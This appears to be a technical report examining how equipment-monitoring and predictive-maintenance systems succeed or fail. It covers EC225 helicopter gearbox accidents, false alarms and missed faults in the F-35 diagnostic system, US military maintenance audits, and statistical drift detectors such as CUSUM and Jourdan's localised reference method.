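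After the next morning's flight, both indicators were amber. The engineers checked the sump chip detector, which was clean, and three related indicators, which had risen slightly but were within their limits. They put the helicopter on close monitoring for ten flight hours, as the manual instructed, and sent a report to Eurocopter. The shaft failed on the next flight, while they waited for an answer. Eurocopter said later that it would have advised completing the ten hours before deciding whether to inspect or replace the gearbox.

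The engineers' response was correct according to the manual, but the manual allowed more time than the crack did. Suppose a fault gives L hours of warning, engineers download the data every T hours, and the warning begins at a random point between downloads. The chance that they see it before the part breaks is

P = min(1, L/T)

With 4.62 hours of warning, the chance of a download during that period is 46% if downloads happen every ten hours and 18% if they happen every 25 hours, the longest normal interval in the UK guidance. These figures are optimistic because they assume that engineers ground the helicopter as soon as they see an alert. G-REDW's engineers saw two alerts in time but had no instruction to ground the helicopter.

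On G-CHCN, the alert never reached an engineer. After the first ditching, G-CHCN's operator had started downloading data every time a helicopter returned to base. In July, Eurocopter limited close monitoring to shafts within a range of serial numbers. G-CHCN's shaft was outside that range, so the operator went back to daily downloads. The last download was on the morning of 21 October, and the next flight, that afternoon, would have produced no alerts. On the morning of 22 October, the helicopter flew out from Aberdeen and back, and the gear-meshing indicator passed its amber limit and then its red limit, with four readings in a row above red. The data card stayed in the helicopter, which took off again and ditched.

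The failure here was in data handling, since the sensor and the threshold were good enough. It resulted from a mistaken judgment about which shafts were at risk. G-REDW's shaft had flown only 167 hours, while G-CHCN's had flown 3,845, more than any other EC225 shaft.

### Whether the monitoring had decayed

None of the four accidents shows a monitor that once detected this kind of fault and later stopped detecting it. Evidence suggests that vibration monitoring had never worked for the planet gears. By August 2010, a review had found no change in the vibration data for any known case of flaking on the outer races of these planet bearings. Metal debris had led to every removal. The wrong gear ratios may explain part of this record, but not why the level indicators also showed nothing. A drift detector would not have helped with G-REDL, because the readings from the failing gear's stage looked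 like those from healthy helicopters.

Part of G-REDL's monitoring had silently degraded before the crash. In 2007, Eurocopter issued instructions to move the accelerometer for the first stage of planet gears to an accessory gearbox and have the second-stage sensor cover both stages. The new software made this change for the first-stage gears but not for their bearings, so the system kept assessing those bearings using vibration from the accessory gearbox. Two of the bearing indicators began to rise in October 2008, when mechanics changed that gearbox. Nobody discovered the mistake until investigators looked into the trend after the accident. It played no role in the crash, as the gear that broke was in the second stage.

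The chip detector is a less clear case of distribution shift. Eurocopter had designed it for flaking, which releases many particles as it slowly spreads. Certification tests showed that the detector caught enough of them to give adequate warning. A fatigue crack grows faster and sheds fewer particles, so a single chip from a crack can be much more serious than one from flaking. The faults in service therefore differed from those in the tests, which fits the broad definition of distribution shift. But there is no evidence that the gears became more likely to crack after the detector was introduced. "Blind spot" is the more accurate term, and retraining an alarm on old flaking cases would not have removed it.

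Distribution shift better describes what happened to the engineers' own forecasts. Before the 2012 accidents, the AS332 and EC225 fleets had flown about 4.5 million hours without a report of corrosion on these shafts, and Eurocopter assumed that oil mist would keep protecting them. But the EC225 put about 15% more load on the splines at the top of its shaft. Spline wear produced more iron oxide, which trapped moisture on G-CHCN's shaft and caused the pit. On G-REDW, moisture had probably collected beside a plastic plug. Eurocopter had also underestimated the stress in the shaft. When it corrected the calculation, the safety factor where G-REDW's crack began fell from 5.4 to 2.1, which the European regulator still considered acceptable for a shaft without corrosion.

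The forecast for the planet gears was further off. At certification, Eurocopter put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus Helicopters says the Super Puma family has flown over 5.4 million hours. At one failure per billion hours, the expected number of failures in that time would be 0.0054, yet two helicopters had crashed because of these gears. The true discrepancy is larger, because the total includes hours flown by older models with different gears.

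Certification had not considered this failure mode, but the danger was not entirely new. In 1980, a planet gear broke up in an older Puma in Brunei, killing all 12 people aboard. The chip detector had worked well, collecting large amounts of metal for six weeks, but maintenance staff had misunderstood an unfamiliar metric term in the limit for allowable debris. Despite that accident, when Eurocopter set up its program for examining worn parts from the AS332 L2, it judged that damage to a planet gear's race would not affect the helicopter's safety.

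### Faults caught and faults nobody counted

Chip detection has often worked on these gearboxes. Eurocopter recorded nine cases of planet-gear flaking on the AS332 L2 between 2001 and 2009, and the list is incomplete because overhaul shops reportedly threw rejected gears away. In 2010 alone, G-REDL's operator had seven gearboxes removed for repair after finding particles. G-REDL's planet-gear module came out of service for the same reason in 2004, after 844 flight hours, and the overhaul shop replaced all its planet gears.

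Vibration monitoring works better where the sensor is close to the part. Jarvis and Sleight say it is effective for the bearings on the tail rotor's drive shaft, and the US Army also reports successes on its helicopters. The manufacturer tested seven cracked EC225 shafts on a rig and one in flight, and found that the gear-meshing indicator passed the red limit once a crack was about 100 mm long. The two accidents bring the total to ten shafts, but the US Army would want 22 without a miss before it trusted an indicator.

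The test also shows that the warning comes late. The cracks took an estimated 14 to 31 flight hours to grow from the first visible growth mark to failure. The indicator passed its amber threshold only when a seventh to a third of that time was left.

Recall cannot be calculated from these successes without a count of the misses, which accident reports cannot supply. The number of accidents also would not distinguish a monitor that caught 95 of 100 dangerous faults from one that caught five of ten, since each would leave five accidents to investigate. Accident reports are far more useful for explaining a single failure, because investigators can trace a crack back to a pit thinner than a sheet of paper and check an engineer's account against the data card.

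Precision is just as uncertain, which makes it hard to judge the engineers who dismissed the particle on G-REDL. If, say, 99 out of 100 particles found soon after a rotor-head replacement are harmless, engineers who dismiss them will nearly always be right, but accident investigators will see only the case where they were wrong. The real proportion is unknown, and at the time the operator and Eurocopter had no formal process for sending teardown results back to the people who had acted on an alert.

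### What regulators changed

Within weeks of the G-REDL accident, the European Aviation Safety Agency ordered inspections of the planet-gear chip detector every ten flight hours or after the last flight of the day, and then had operators remove the ring of magnets that had been intercepting debris. Eurocopter rewrote its guide to identifying particles, adding colour pictures and a warning that a fatigue crack may release only a few particles.

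Jarvis and Sleight also recommended that Eurocopter add another way of detecting damage, such as laboratory analysis of the oil. Eurocopter had stopped supporting oil analysis in 1986, partly because of the cost and unjustified gearbox removals. They asked the UK regulator to add teardown feedback to its guidance on vibration monitoring, and the European agency to research better ways to monitor planet bearings. Newer systems could monitor planet gears individually, but the bearings were still difficult to monitor.

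After the first ditching in 2012, the European agency required downloads every three flight hours for certain EC225 shafts, then relaxed the interval to four. After G-CHCN ditched, the agency restored the three-hour interval and applied it to every shaft. At that interval, if a warning began 4.6 hours before a shaft broke, at least one download before the break would always show it. The UK regulator also barred helicopters with the affected shafts from commercial flights over hostile areas until July 2013.

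By then, Eurocopter had moved the most important check into the helicopter. According to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, new software calculated the gear-meshing indicator during flight and turned on a cockpit light if it exceeded the limit, which Eurocopter had lowered to 0.2 for the whole fleet. The light also came on if a reading was invalid or if the system had taken no reading for 30 minutes, so that crews would not mistake missing data for a sign of a healthy shaft.

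None of this prevented the planet-gear failure on LN-OJF. In 1989, US regulators began requiring critical parts to tolerate small flaws, but the requirement did not apply to the EC225's planet gears because their design had hardly changed since the AS332 L2. The Accident Investigation Board Norway judged the follow-up to G-REDL insufficient, found weaknesses in the current European certification rules for large helicopters, and issued 12 safety recommendations.

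## Government tests and audits of military aircraft, ships and vehicles

The US Defense Department has measured how often the F-35 fighter's monitoring system is wrong by counting its false alarms and missed faults across many aircraft. An accident investigation can't measure this because it traces one broken part. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 in three versions: the F-35A for the Air Force, the F-35B for vertical landing, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers.

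The F-35's designers wanted the aircraft to diagnose its own faults and eventually forecast them. After a flight, maintainers download fault data to a ground system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which automatically creates work orders. Forecasting was still immature when the Pentagon's test office examined it, with 16 algorithms for the aircraft and 63 for its engine. The results below therefore concern diagnosis.

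### False alarms on the F-35

The test office finished its F-35 report in February 2024, using maintenance data from December 2018 to September 2019. A redacted version became public only that November, after a watchdog group obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. Capaccio reported in *Declassified Pentagon F-35 study details reliability, security woes for America's costliest weapon* that the false-alarm rate was one per hour, against a requirement of one per 50 hours. All three F-35 variants missed the requirement by at least this margin, and the F-35B raised about twice as many false alarms per hour as the other two.

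Most of these false alarms caused little work on the aircraft. Supervisors signed off about 95% of them without sending anyone to look, and the other 5% took an average of one hour each to dismiss. At one false alarm per flight hour, 1,000 flight hours would bring 950 needless sign-offs and about 50 hours of needless troubleshooting. US F-35As needed about 5,000 hours of hands-on maintenance for the same amount of flying, so the needless troubleshooting would equal about 1% of that. Three alarms in more than 46,000 flight hours falsely reported a danger to the flight.

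The greater danger is that a supervisor used to dismissing alarms will dismiss a real one. If the system also found one real fault every ten flight hours, only 9% of its alarms would be right, compared with 83% if it barely met the requirement. The false-alarm rate alone cannot show how many real faults supervisors signed off by mistake.

The false alarms arose partly because the aircraft kept changing. Before the tests began, engineers had added filters to ALIS to stop known false alarms from generating work orders. They continued to refine the filters, but new software and hardware versions tended to produce new false alarms, and the filters lagged behind.

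The operator's own updates cause this distribution shift. A filter works like a list of fault codes that engineers know to be harmless on a given version of the aircraft. After an update, a healthy aircraft may send codes that are not on the list, so precision should fall after each update and recover as engineers extend the filters. One average rate for the whole test period cannot reveal this cycle, so the F-35 is an example of frequent false alarms but not of a measured decline in precision.

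An outdated filter could also hide real faults. Suppose a software bug triggers a low-pressure code when a pump's pressure is normal, and engineers filter out that code. If a later update fixes the bug, the code becomes a correct warning, but the filter still discards it and no work order appears. That would be silent degradation in the strict sense, and maintainers might not discover it unless someone rechecked the old filters after every update.

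The F-35 has had many updates since 2019. The test office, formally the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviews the program every year. Its review for fiscal year 2025, *F-35 Lightning II*, reports that the last three software releases for most of the fleet needed at least 28 versions in total, although the program had planned ten. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the newest release that year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. By September 2025, Lockheed Martin had also delivered 158 aircraft with new main computers and displays. The deficiencies may not involve fault diagnosis, but each new version may require further changes to the filters. The review gives no new false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the filters have kept pace with the updates.

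### Missed faults and mistrust

The test office also estimated recall, which it calls the fault detection rate. If D is the number of faults that the system detected, and M is the number that it should have detected but a person reported first, then

detection rate = D / (D + M)

The result was 98% for the F-35B and F-35C, which met the requirement, and 87% for the F-35A. The F-35A's diagnostic system may not have been worse, because its pilots reported faults at a much higher rate. Suppose the system detected 980 faults on each version. A result of 98% would then mean that people reported 20 faults the system missed, and 87% would mean they reported about 146. If F-35B pilots encountered as many undetected faults as F-35A pilots but reported only 20, their aircraft would score 98% with a system no better than the F-35A's. The test office warned that the two higher figures might be optimistic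 for this reason.

Of the confirmed misses on the F-35A, 74% were critical failures, which prevent the aircraft from performing a specific mission. They involved many different components, so fixing one or two would not have helped much. The test office described the diagnostic system as immature, with important gaps in coverage. This suggests that many of the misses were failures the system had no way to detect.

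F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. DOT&E notes that ALIS cannot log these restarts automatically and that pilots have historically underreported them, so the reliability figures make the aircraft look more reliable than it is. In every annual report since fiscal year 2022, the office has asked for the health management system to detect and record the restarts.

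Maintainers did not trust ALIS. All three test squadrons kept their own records of important details about their aircraft and equipment, each in its own way. Besides giving false alarms, ALIS sometimes showed contradictory information, such as listing the same panel as installed on one page and removed on another. In 29% of survey responses, users reported that it had crashed or failed. Maintainers also lacked the information they needed to tell real fault codes from harmless ones. The contractor's field engineers had that information, so the squadrons depended on contractors to interpret their aircraft's alarms.

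Capaccio quotes Lockheed Martin's response that the F-35 meets or exceeds its contractual reliability requirements and that almost 90% of its components perform better than required. The Pentagon's F-35 program office defended the aircraft's combat performance and said it was still working on reliability and availability. Neither quoted reply addresses false alarms.

The company's claim can be true even though the aircraft failed the tests. The diagnostic system met a contract specification to narrow a fault to three or fewer components, but it missed the military's requirement to identify a single one. More reliable components also do not make alarms more accurate.

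### What auditors found in 2022

Two audits in 2022 covered the rest of the armed forces, and neither could establish how well the forecasts worked. The Department of Defense Inspector General dropped that question because no weapon system met the modest standard for full implementation, which required crews to replace parts regularly because of forecasts, outside a test or pilot program. The Department had issued its first policy on the subject 20 years earlier. In 2003, the Inspector General could not draw conclusions about the program's effectiveness either, because the program was so new.

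Military units had no standard way to mark parts removed because they were forecast to fail. Units usually hand in a broken part to get a replacement, and a condition code records the old part's state for the supply system. A part removed on a forecast still works, so if it has no code of its own, a depot might test it, find nothing wrong and put it back on the shelf.

The Air Force had made more progress than the Department as a whole. By January 2022 it was tracking 16 types of aircraft with software that counted the parts removed each month because of forecasts, but the counts did not show how many of those parts were really failing.

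The Air Force chose components of the KC-135 refuelling tanker for forecasting partly because it had enough spares, but GAO found that the spares had run out after three years. If the forecasts were good, crews had mostly made replacements earlier than they otherwise would have, and demand should later settle. If many of the forecasts were wrong, crews were using spares on aircraft that didn't need them, and the shortage would continue. The shortage could help to show which explanation is right, because when a tanker keeps flying with a flagged part, maintainers can check the forecast against what happens to the part, as long as somebody records it.

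Some of the input data were also wrong. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flight hours to meet training requirements. This makes scheduled maintenance come too early, and the Army is trying to use sensor data to record the hours more accurately. That correction could itself make a forecasting model less accurate. If pilots overstate their hours by 10%, a part that fails after 1,000 real hours appears in the records as failing after 1,100. A model trained on those records and then given accurate hours would predict the failure 100 hours too late.

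Most of the services had no measures specific to predictive maintenance, so they judged it by general figures, such as the share of aircraft fit for a mission, which also depend on spare parts, staffing and the age of the fleet. The Navy, the exception, tracked how much of its maintenance was reactive, preventive (scheduled) or predictive, and set targets for one aircraft and one class of ship.

On the Navy's DDG-51 destroyers, 55% of maintenance was reactive in 2021 and none was predictive. The Navy wanted 38% to be reactive and 24% predictive by 2025. Accurate predictions would help it meet these targets, but it could also meet them with needless replacements that prevented no breakdowns. For example, if 55 of 100 jobs were reactive and 45 preventive, and a bad algorithm added 45 needless replacements, reactive work would fall to 55 of 145 jobs, or 38%, and predictive work would rise to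 31%.

The Navy had tested how a crew responded to forecasts on only one ship, the USS *Mason*, which was one of these destroyers. In the first demonstration, sailors did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were incorrect. Before the second, engineers corrected the algorithms and the Navy coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Because both changes came at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The higher response rate also does not show that the prompts were correct.

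Both audits treat mechanics' reluctance mainly as a problem of military culture, to be solved with training and leadership. On the *Mason*, the sailors had good reason to be sceptical. Coaching them without correcting the algorithms might have led them to act on the system's output more often and made maintenance worse. In the first demonstration, the system was faulty from the start, so it had not declined from an earlier period of good performance.

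### The successes that the services reported

The services gave GAO many examples of good results.

| Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in costs avoided over six years |
| About 2,500 Army wheeled vehicles | $24 million in costs avoided over six years |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | 29 emergency landings avoided, and $100 million in costs avoided over five years |
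| About 400 Navy jets of the F/A-18 family | $110 million in costs avoided, and about 80% fewer physiological episodes |
| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | 32% less downtime after 18 months |
| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million and 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance avoided in under two years |

The Army also credits predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious aircraft accidents. In one case, sensors on an AH-64 Apache attack helicopter detected a malfunction in a nose gearbox, which carries power from an engine. The gearbox might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the early detection may have saved two lives and the aircraft. This is believable, and one such warning may justify many false alarms. But because of censoring by intervention, nobody knows how long the gearbox would have lasted.

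The evidence for the H-1 is better in one respect, because mechanics confirmed alarms by finding real damage, including cracked and contaminated bearings. The figure of 29 emergency landings avoided is less certain, since it depends on how likely each damaged part was to cause one. If the Navy's analysts assumed a chance of one in two and the true chance was one in ten, the number avoided would be about six. The $100 million was a useful saving, but it came from changing the maintenance intervals for gearboxes and other components. That improved scheduled maintenance, but it does not show that anyone can forecast the failure of an individual gearbox.

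The Navy uses the term "physiological episodes" for cases in which pilots become impaired in flight through lack of oxygen, loss of cabin pressure or other causes. Across the F/A-18 family, these rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. In 2019 the Navy introduced the Hornet Health Assessment and Readiness Tool, which flags components that are wearing out. The Navy says episodes then fell by about 80%. A fall of that size from the 2017 peak would leave about 33 a year, still well above the 2010 number.

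The tool may have caused much of the fall, but comparing the number of episodes before and after its introduction cannot show how much. Changes to the aircraft or to pilot training in the same years would also have reduced the number. The Navy introduced the tool after a steep rise in episodes, so if the peak was partly chance, some fall was likely anyway. The Navy could have tested the tool's effect better by introducing it in some squadrons a year before others and comparing the two groups.

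These examples leave out false alarms and failures that came without warning, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The 29 avoided landings could have come from 30 alarms or 3,000. Army officials acknowledged to GAO that they could not show cause and effect, but they were confident of the benefits, and they may be right. The clearest precision figure in the audit comes from an airline, which claims that more than 95% of its predictive maintenance prompts are valid. That figure does not measure how many failures the airline's system misses.

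### What has changed since the audits

In September 2023, nine months later than officials had told the Inspector General to expect, the Defense Department created a supply code, U, for parts removed on a forecast. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) describes such parts as serviceable but with a "limited remaining life before failure". That description assumes the forecast was right, even though nobody has inspected the part yet. The code by itself only shows how many parts were removed on a forecast, but if depots also record what they find when they inspect those parts, analysts will be able to calculate the forecasts' precision.

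Creating a code also does not ensure that people use it. DPAS's *Condition Code U ADC 1434* (2023) is a request to add the code to one of the military's warehouse systems. It was filed two weeks after the Department issued the code, and it called for staff to first ask the system's customers which of them wanted it.

GAO made 16 recommendations, four for each service, and GAO had closed nine of them as implemented by January 2026.

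| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one organization in charge | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Write an implementation plan with milestones | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Set metrics and goals | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Closed | Open |

All four services now have an organization in charge of predictive maintenance, and three have a plan that satisfied GAO. Only the Navy has satisfied GAO on measuring results. The Army expected to work on metrics in 2027, when its first formal predictive maintenance programs are due. The Air Force had promised metrics by December 2025 and monitoring procedures by June 2026, but as of January 2026 it had not updated GAO on either.

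The Navy's metrics now include the average time between failures and the hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flight hour. In April 2025 it issued guidance for reporting them annually. These metrics are better than the old ones, which measured shares of work, because needless replacements would add to the scheduled hours. But they measure the condition of the fleet rather than the accuracy of the model. If recall fell in the same year that a manufacturer introduced a more reliable pump, breakdowns might stay level and nobody would notice the decline.

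The DoD Inspector General's 12 recommendations are harder to track. Undated public entries list the recommendations for Army and Navy strategic plans as still open. GAO has accepted plans from both services, so the entries may be out of date, or the Inspector General may want something more.

### New military tools in 2026

The armed forces have continued to buy and build these systems while the work on metrics remains unfinished. DefenseScoop's *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record* reports that the Air Force has chosen an AI tool called PANDA as its official predictive maintenance system. In October 2026, *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines* (Singsit, 2026) reported an award to apply a company's forecasting tools to a type of fighter engine. The same month, Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform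 Army maintenance* (2026) covered an Army tool meant to relieve soldiers of mental and administrative work. Evidence that such tools are accurate has to come from their use rather than from announcements of this kind, which can explain what the tools are for.

In 2026, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command told senators that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the fighting with Iran. The tool sends crews intelligence about threats within seconds (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). It does not look for worn parts, so its combat record is not evidence for or against predictive maintenance.

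The most detailed recent maintenance claim concerns the C-130J transport aircraft. BINDT's *KC-135 and C-130J set for data-driven maintenance programme* (2019) named it as one of the next two aircraft to join the Air Force's predictive maintenance program. *How airmen are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) describes the Advanced Maintenance Analytics and Troubleshooting System (AMATS), which airmen have since developed themselves. AMATS analyses the aircraft's fault data to identify what broke and why, and to forecast when it might break again.

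When the Air Force bought the C-130J, it did not pay for access to the detailed system data because it believed the aircraft could more or less diagnose itself. But Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had not predicted some of the errors that occurred, and warnings were often little more specific than a car's "check engine" light. Mechanics would replace the part most likely to be at fault, then the next most likely, and many of these parts cost tens of thousands of dollars. Airmen call this "swaptronics". It also produces poor training data, because if a mechanic replaces four parts and the fault disappears, the records show four removals but not which part was bad.

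AMATS has saved $180 million in maintenance costs, according to Roza, and could save billions if the Air Force extends it. Large savings are plausible where mechanics had been replacing parts by trial and error. But the total doesn't measure how often the system identifies the wrong part as faulty, or whether it does so more often after an aircraft receives new software.

The Air Force could check the diagnoses fairly easily. When AMATS identifies a part as the cause of a fault, a mechanic can replace only that part and see whether the fault returns on the next few flights. Recording each result would give a running measure of accuracy, with each diagnosis checked within days. The forecasts are harder to check because once a part is replaced early, no one can observe whether it would have failed as predicted.

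## Experiments on detecting drift without waiting for failures

Checking a forecast can take months, and replacing a part early can make the check impossible. Drift detectors may be faster because they look for changes in data that arrive every hour. Some need no labels, some need a few, and others need one for every prediction. Alerts help an operator only if they tend to come when the model's accuracy has fallen.

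### Watching the inputs

The simplest detectors compare recent sensor readings with readings from a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one sensor at a time. For each value x, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference readings at or below x, and F_live(x) the same share for recent readings. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_live(x)|

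Suppose 80% of last year's vibration readings were below 3 g but only 65% of this month's are, and the gap is no larger at any other value. D, the largest gap, is then 0.15. With n readings in each period, the test detects a change at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This limit is 0.19 for 100 readings and 0.06 for 1,000, so a gap of 0.15 could be chance with 100 readings but counts as drift with 1,000. With 580,000 readings, about a month of the Backblaze disk log, a gap of about a quarter of a percentage point counts as drift.

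The population stability index (PSI) sorts readings into bins and compares the share in each. If bin i held a share q_i of the reference readings and holds p_i of the recent ones,

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) · ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose a helicopter unit used to fly 50% of its hours with light loads, 40% with medium loads and 10% with heavy ones, and now flies 30%, 40% and 30%. The three terms are 0.10, 0 and 0.22, so the index is 0.32. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 is negligible and one above 0.25 is a major shift. The rule does not adjust for sample size. With ten bins and 100 readings in each period, the index averages about 0.18 even when the underlying distribution has not changed.

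Both methods could raise an alert when the unit's duties change, even if the model works just as well under heavy loads. But they wouldn't raise one if a redesigned bearing began to fail at readings that used to be safe, because no method can detect such a change from the inputs alone.

### Watching the errors or the model

Detectors that track a model's errors avoid both problems, but they need labels. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes them as the most widely studied kind. One of the best known, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), computes the error rate p_i over the first i labelled predictions and its standard error, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores the values from the point where p + s was lowest, and signals drift when

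p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

In the earlier example of 1,000 gearboxes, a fall in recall from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the model's error rate from about 1.2% to 1.8%. If the model makes one prediction per gearbox per year, the alert limit after one good year is 2.2%, which a model with a 1.8% error rate may never reach. After ten good years, the limit falls to 1.5%, but DDM would still need about six more years of outcomes to raise an alert, because it averages the new errors with the old ones.

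Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) deals with old data differently. As *DriftGuard* (2026) explains, it keeps a window of variable length and looks for significant differences between parts of it. In its simple form, it tries different ways of cutting the window into n₀ older results and n₁ newer ones, and discards the older part if the two average error rates differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) )

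Here n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and δ controls the rate of false alerts. For two years of gearbox outcomes split at the midpoint, with δ at 5%, the error rates must differ by 11 percentage points to trigger an alert, but the actual rise is 0.6 points. Error-based detectors suit a system that gets thousands of outcomes a day, but not a small fleet with rare failures. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* warns that these detectors can alert late when drift is gradual, even with plenty of labels.

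A third group of detectors monitors the model itself. Engineers can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's confidence scores, or only on the inputs that most influence its predictions. They can also compare embeddings, which are the numbers a neural network computes in its inner layers. The digital-twin review cites a project that did this for forecasts of tyre life. The aim of all these methods is to ignore changes that don't affect the predictions.

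Jourdan's (2024) dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, reviewed 58 studies of drift detectors that work without labels. Thirty-four studies covered detectors that monitor the model's inputs, 18 its confidence and six its embeddings. Jourdan excluded detectors that need labels, arguing that factories can't supply them continuously. This is true of most machine monitoring, but chemical plants that test their product daily are an exception.

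### One control chart, step by step

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) dates from 1954 and can track any of these quantities. Take the gap between a gearbox's observed and predicted temperature. Suppose that in healthy operation the gap averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Dividing each gap by 2 gives a standardised reading z_t. The chart starts at S₀ = 0 and updates with every reading:

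S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

With k = 0.5, a reading raises the sum only if it is more than half a standard deviation above normal. Otherwise the sum shrinks, though never below zero. The chart raises an alert when S_t reaches 5. In this example, the gearbox starts to run 2 degrees hotter after the fourth reading, a shift of one standard deviation.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
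|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

The alert comes at the ninth reading after the change, although no single reading is remarkable. This delay is typical, because z averages 1 after the shift, so the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading and takes about ten readings to reach 5. Before the shift, the sum tends to fall by 0.5 per reading, and a false alert comes about once every 930 readings. An alarm that triggers when a single reading exceeds three standard deviations would take 44 readings on average to catch the same shift, with a false alert about every 740.

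The chart takes longer to detect smaller shifts, about 38 readings for half a standard deviation and about 140 for a quarter. It also detects only increases. Engineers run a second sum that adds −z_t − k to catch decreases, such as when an accelerometer starts to read low or a cooling change hides overheating. The two sums together give a false alert about every 465 readings.

### Two hundred sensors, and readings that resemble each other

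With hourly readings, one upward chart gives a false alert about every 39 days, which most operators could tolerate. A fleet with 200 such sensors would get about five false alerts a day if their readings are independent. To restore the rate of one every 39 days for the whole fleet, engineers would have to raise the alert level from 5 to about 10.3. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 21 readings instead of ten.

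Two-sample tests have the same problem. When nothing has changed, engineers who run 200 Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests at the 5% level should still expect ten false alerts each time. Jourdan recommends the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.025%. With 100 readings per period, this raises the smallest gap that counts as drift from 0.19 to 0.30, which makes the tests less sensitive to a real change in one sensor.

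Correlation in time is harder to deal with. The figure of 930 holds only if each reading is independent of the one before, but a gearbox that is warm now will probably still be warm a minute later. Suppose the temperature changes so slowly that readings come in runs of ten nearly identical values. A run one standard deviation above normal then adds 0.5 to the sum ten times, which is enough by itself to trigger an alert. About 16% of runs are at least that high, so false alerts come on average at least once every 63 readings. Keeping only every tenth reading solves this, but the chart then takes about 100 of the original readings to detect a real shift.

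Longer windows don't always help, because wear changes slowly. For example, half of the reference data might come from new milling tools and half from worn ones, with clearly different vibration. If a machine uses one tool for days, its recent readings will all resemble the same half of the reference data. D is then 0.5, a large and highly significant gap, even though the tool's behavior is fully consistent with the model.

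*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds are not viable for industrial data, and describes an adaptive one. The method measures how far each window of data differs from the reference, builds a distribution of these differences, and tests whether the latest one is unusual. This accounts for the machine's normal variation if the early windows cover it. But like other adaptive thresholds, it could gradually adjust to a slow decline and fail to detect it.

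### Milling machines in Darmstadt

Jourdan proposed a different remedy, localised reference drift detection. It compares recent data only with the most similar part of the reference data:

1. Take a window of recent readings and the model's prediction for each.
2. For each reading, find its nearest neighbours among the reference readings whose true label matches that prediction.
3. Pool these neighbours and remove duplicates.
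4. Run a two-sample test between the recent readings and this local reference set.

If all the recent readings come from a worn tool, the test compares them with readings from other worn tools. If the machine has changed, even the nearest neighbours will be far away, and the test should report drift.

The first experiment used a small milling machine with an accelerometer. Seven types of model classified cutting tools as new or worn. Jourdan then changed the process in four ways and measured the models' accuracy and the detectors' performance. Jourdan tested each detector on windows of 50 readings (about eight minutes of milling) from unchanged and changed conditions. The table shows the models' average accuracy and the F1 scores of three detectors. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R).

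| Condition | Model accuracy | F1, Kolmogorov–Smirnov on all features | F1, localised reference | F1, random forest's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | – | – | – |
| Plate mounted slightly crooked | 95.8% | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| More powerful spindle motor | 83.4% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tool with three cutting edges, not two | 55.1% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Feed rate 10% higher | 53.7% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

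A detector that always raises an alert scores 0.67 when half of the windows have changed, so the ordinary test was useless here. The localised method found the three changes that did serious harm and mostly ignored the crooked plate, which lowered the models' accuracy by less than three points. Its alerts tracked real losses in accuracy, and it used no labels from the changed conditions.

However, the alerts did not show how much accuracy was lost. The new motor reduced accuracy by 15 points and the higher feed rate reduced it by 45, but both produced the same detection score. A score of 0.92 may also mean many false alerts. If the method caught every changed window, it must have flagged about 17% of the unchanged ones, although the significance level Jourdan set should have allowed only 0.5%. Only two tools were available for testing, so some false alerts may reflect quirks of individual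 tools.

Jourdan also acknowledges that the method is insensitive to changes in how often each kind of reading occurs. It may therefore miss a shift to heavier loads that lowers a model's recall, because every heavy-load reading still has close neighbours in the reference data.

Monitoring confidence scores worked well for the random forest and poorly for most other models. A decision tree's scores never produced an alert, even when its accuracy had fallen to 56% with the three-edged tool. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's confidence scores will fall when its accuracy does.

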